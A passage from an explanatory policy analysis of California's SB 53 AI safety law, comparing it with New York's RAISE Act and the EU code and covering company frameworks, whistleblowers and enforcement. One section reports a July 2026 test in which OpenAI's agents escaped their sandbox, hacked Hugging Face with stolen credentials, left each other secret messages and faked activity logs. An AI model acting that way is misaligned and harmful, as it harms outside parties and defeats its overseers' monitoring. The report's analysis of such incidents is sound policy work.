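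The company may not use a contract to prevent these reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers also have to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report every month and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. Google therefore needs such a channel even if its framework doesn't describe one.

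*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. Earlier drafts had also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. The narrower eligibility matters because people outside the safety teams may hold the best evidence. Someone in finance might know how much computing power a safety team received, and a contractor might have run the test that a company left out of its system card.

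California's general whistleblower law already protects most employees who report a suspected violation of the law to the government, and breaking a published framework can now be such a violation. Calling protection for these reports an "illusion" is therefore probably too strong. But employees outside the group that SB 53 covers may have no protection when they report dangers that break no rule, which were the main concern of the people who signed the "right to warn" letter.

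SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or independent safety organisations, so if Korbak, Wang and Balesni did share confidential information with such an organisation, the statute wouldn't protect that disclosure. They would have a better case if they had also raised concerns inside OpenAI and could show that this contributed to their dismissal.

From 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual summary of the reports from covered employees, without identifying the employees. That should give outsiders a count that doesn't come from the companies, although a low number could again mean that staff were afraid to report.

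## When the law makes the promise binding

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It is therefore illegal for such a company to violate its own framework, so an employee can report a violation to the state's attorney general.

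### What California requires

The act applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Only "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, need a framework. A start-up with little revenue could train one of the world's most capable models without publishing a framework. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but the act's civil penalty applies only to large developers.

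A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

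The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. But the legislature didn't say how low a threshold or how strong a safeguard should be, so a company can comply by describing a loose approach. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the act and similar laws. In it, the company says that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, a promise it could hardly break even if it consulted none.

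| What the company produces | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days, with a justification | The public, apart from redactions |
| Report on a new model, which can be part of a system card | By the day of release | The public, apart from redactions |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
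| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | The same office |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can't obtain the incident reports or the summaries on internal use through a records request. From 2027 the emergency office will publish an anonymised yearly report on incidents. The state may therefore learn about internal models unknown to outsiders, but it will usually see only the company's own summary.

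The act does little to stop a company from amending its promises. A company can change its framework and publish the new text and its reasons a month later. Anthropic sets a stricter deadline in its own policy, where it promises to publish changes by the day they take effect.

The act also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This probably covers statements about voluntary policies. Anthropic could drop a voluntary promise without breaking the act, but it would risk a penalty if it dishonestly claimed to be keeping one.

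Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. That is far less than the cost of delaying a major model. If keeping a promise would cost $100 million and the company has a 20% chance of getting caught, the maximum fine for one violation adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of breaking it. A public finding that the company broke the law would probably hurt it more than the fine.

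Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, limited reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, and made the assessments of internal use confidential. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

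### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have followed California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its main duties are due to begin in January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by CSIS, another think tank, found that RAISE gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and, unlike most such rules, has no whistleblower protections.

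The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code also sets a standard for the framework itself, since signatories commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework (quoted in METR, 2025). A European regulator could therefore object that a framework is too weak, while California's attorney general, under SB 53, mostly has to take the framework as the company wrote it.

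The EU's AI Office also sees more than the public does. Signatories give it their full framework and a report on each covered model, but may publish only summaries. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a longer European document.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed; main duties due to start in January 2027 | In use since August 2025; fines under the AI Act possible since August 2026 |
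| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. But the fine is for breaking the AI Act, so a company that departs from the code could still argue that it met its legal duties another way.

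### One framework for the law and another for the company

SB 53 requires a company to follow a framework, but the company decides which document counts as its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document.

In December 2025 Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said it would use to comply with SB 53. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its "voluntary safety policy", describing what the company considered best practice. Anthropic also wrote that the law ensured companies' transparency practices couldn't be "abandoned quietly later". Two months later it openly dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 couldn't have prevented this, because the promise was in the voluntary policy.

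Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy and says it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic describes the framework more favourably, saying it covers the company's risk tiers, approach to safeguards, protection of model weights and response to incidents. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can describe its approach to safeguards without promising specific ones.

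OpenAI's legal document sorts dangerous capabilities into three tiers. For hacking, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the High and Critical levels in the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI's promises at each level differ greatly between the two documents.

| If a model can... | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | High: specified safeguards, including some against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Tier 2: "appropriate safety mitigations" |
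| Devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a goal | Critical: halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but no explicit duty to halt development |

The legal document says that OpenAI "may" approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. A strict reader could infer that development must otherwise stop. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and the document gives no figure for it.

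The voluntary promise seems to have had some effect. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it could add stronger security controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The legal document did not clearly require this pause.

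The legal document is broader, however, because it covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, neither of which has its own risk category in the voluntary one. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and the legal document applies the framework's relevant parts to specific regulations.

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping two documents. A company that could be fined for every sentence of its voluntary policy would probably cut the more ambitious ones, whereas a separate legal document lets it keep experimenting in the voluntary policy. But the public may then assume that the stricter promises are legally binding when only the looser ones are. The confusion also affects critics. The Midas Project based its February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI has since named a different document as its framework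 under SB 53.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards assigned the model a risk tier or contained a section on any of the framework's four categories: hacking, weapons capable of mass casualties, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

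OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" in its compliance. It pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks, and repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach. It had tested the new models under that framework and published the results.

OpenAI did not promise four tiers for every model. Its framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI says is often better handled by monitoring a model after release. OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. For hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, a careful reader could work out the tier from the matching level in the Preparedness Framework. For instance, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking, which corresponds to Tier 3.

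The complaint is strongest on loss of control, where the Preparedness Framework has no matching category. OpenAI writes in the legal document that it currently estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from loss of control. SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework, and their results, by the day it releases a model. If OpenAI made that estimate for GPT-6 Astra, it should have published a summary. If it made no estimate, it seems to have departed from its framework.

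OpenAI's best defence is probably that it had already published the substance under other headings. Its safety overview for the model compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on several kinds of unsafe behaviour, and SB 53 doesn't require a company to use the word "tier". A court would then have to decide whether scattered test results amount to a summary of an assessment. That question is narrower than the one in the February dispute, and a court could answer much of it from public documents.

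Even if OpenAI lost, the fine would be small for a company that, by Gallagher's figure, was worth $730 billion earlier in the year. The act doesn't specify how to count violations. Three releases might count as three violations, for a maximum of $3 million, or as nine, one for each of the three categories with tiers in each release, for a maximum of $9 million.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The case is an easy test of SB 53 because OpenAI wrote the rules, the alleged breach is in public documents, and the company could fix it by publishing a page or two with each model.

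The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had apparently not sued any of the companies under SB 53 by the end of September. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that he had announced an investigation into the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. On 30 September Bonta said his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic and called the matter a top priority (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). An investigation can take a long time, and his office may be examining other laws as well.

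### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the July hack

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the July incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated system. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the system to the outside, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

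OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at California's emergency office, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a compulsory report, according to Mission Local. The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Incident that a company must report | Whether the July hack fits |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights, and a person dies or is injured | No |
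| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No; the harm was far too small |
| The company loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | No; OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The act's exclusion for tests applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only when the developer designed the test to bring out such deception. KQED describes the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the act expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, METR later found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception that OpenAI hadn't asked for.

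METR's findings came out in late August, after Snow had given his opinion. They strengthen the case for a compulsory report, but someone would still have to show that the deception "materially" increased catastrophic risk, and the act doesn't define that word. A spokesperson for the emergency office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

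Whether OpenAI had to report the hack is also a separate question from whether it followed its framework. In its legal document, OpenAI says it continuously monitors the environments for its most advanced models and runs models in sandboxes with restricted outbound connections by default. These passages are mainly about protecting model weights, so OpenAI could argue that they don't apply to an agent escaping from a test. The attorney general could still ask whether the promised monitoring was working, since Hugging Face noticed the attack first.

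OpenAI had no legal duty to report the incident, so it decided what outsiders could examine. It let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity and had them agree not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

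### What OpenAI then asked for

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as saying the act should "be amended to expand safeguards". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI wanted the law to make companies monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stronger security requirements throughout development.

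Those changes address what went wrong in July better than the current act does. They would apply before release, when outsiders know least, and would require companies to look for incidents that hurt nobody. To inform the public, the legislature would also have to make companies report what they find, preferably including near misses.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could create a "moat" by imposing costs that OpenAI can absorb and smaller developers can't. OpenAI made much the same point in 2025 while arguing for fewer state rules. The act's revenue threshold would limit the problem if the new duties applied only to large developers. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary, and a company's self-interest doesn't make its proposal wrong.

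### Misleading customers or investors

Laws other than SB 53 can also penalize a company for breaking a safety promise. Consumer-protection laws generally forbid companies to deceive customers in ways that matter to the customer, and calling a safety framework voluntary doesn't exempt it.

In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they had concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public (Fortune, 2026). After the July hack, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general, including those of Texas and Florida, wrote to Altman that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told the company to preserve a long list of documents, including any complaints about how it tested its models, and asked it to stop such hacking tests until it could show that it could run them safely.

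The letter doesn't accuse OpenAI of breaking a safety framework, and nobody seems to have won a consumer case over one. It would be hard to show that ordinary customers had read a framework or chosen a product because of it. But the penalties in such a case could be much larger than SB 53's. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count each misled customer separately, so the maximum for misleading 100,000 customers would be $250 million.

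Anthropic's stock market listing brings in investors, who often have more money at stake and better lawyers. Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about anything a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors suing over a false statement in a prospectus generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead, but for most later statements they must show that it acted knowingly or recklessly. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle federal charges that, after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, it had misled investors about the plane's safety.

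The threat of such lawsuits gives Anthropic a strong reason to be candid in its filings, and may help explain why it told investors that it had met its research threshold without announcing this on its policy page. But investors' interests differ from the public's. A company can protect itself by warning shareholders that it may change its safety policies, and then change them. A secret breach that never hurts the share price is unlikely to lead to a claim. Courts also often treat phrases such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague for an investor to rely on, so securities law, too, can reward vague wording.

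### Whether legal force makes promises thinner

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report, argues that legislators face an "evidence dilemma": if they write detailed rules now, they may lock in bad ones, but if they wait, people may get hurt. Ziosi and the other contributors see California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. They would let companies design the practices that the state then checks, because the companies know most about their own systems. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047.

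The pace of change since then gives this argument some support. A law that had listed specific tests in 2025 would already be out of date, because the best models now pass many of the tests companies used then. AEI also considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

So far, California has trusted companies to comply with SB 53 much more than it has checked whether they do. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the act contains no systematic way to check compliance. The events of 2026 fit that prediction well. A watchdog found the missing tiers, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said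 in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The Carnegie contributors accept some of this. They call the act a first step and say California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a way to deal with AI that automates AI research. Since then, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another contributor to the state emergency office that receives the reports. Their report discloses these moves. They don't refute its argument, but they show how few people work on both sides of this regulation.

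Gallagher objects that an audit wouldn't help much either. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because in her view Anthropic designed the document to be easy to comply with. She compares this with financial accounting in the United States, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would set the outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them.

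The two compliance documents support part of her objection. OpenAI left its firmest promise, to halt development, out of the text that the law enforces, as the earlier calculation about vague wording would predict. But it isn't clear that the law weakened OpenAI's promises overall. The Preparedness Framework still exists, and OpenAI appears to have acted on it in August. The legal document also commits the company to assess loss of control, which the voluntary framework doesn't. Without that commitment, the Midas Project would have had no clear promise about loss of control to cite in September.

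Legislators could make thin frameworks less attractive without choosing the tests. They could require each company to name at least one safeguard for each threshold, say what evidence would show that the safeguard was inadequate, and explain any difference between its legal framework and its voluntary one. Anthropic asked for something similar when it endorsed SB 53, writing that the law should require developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards.

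Congress could remove these obligations in the United States, because federal law can override SB 53. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. If Congress did that, companies could go back to treating their frameworks as voluntary in the United States, though those that had signed the European code would still have obligations under it.
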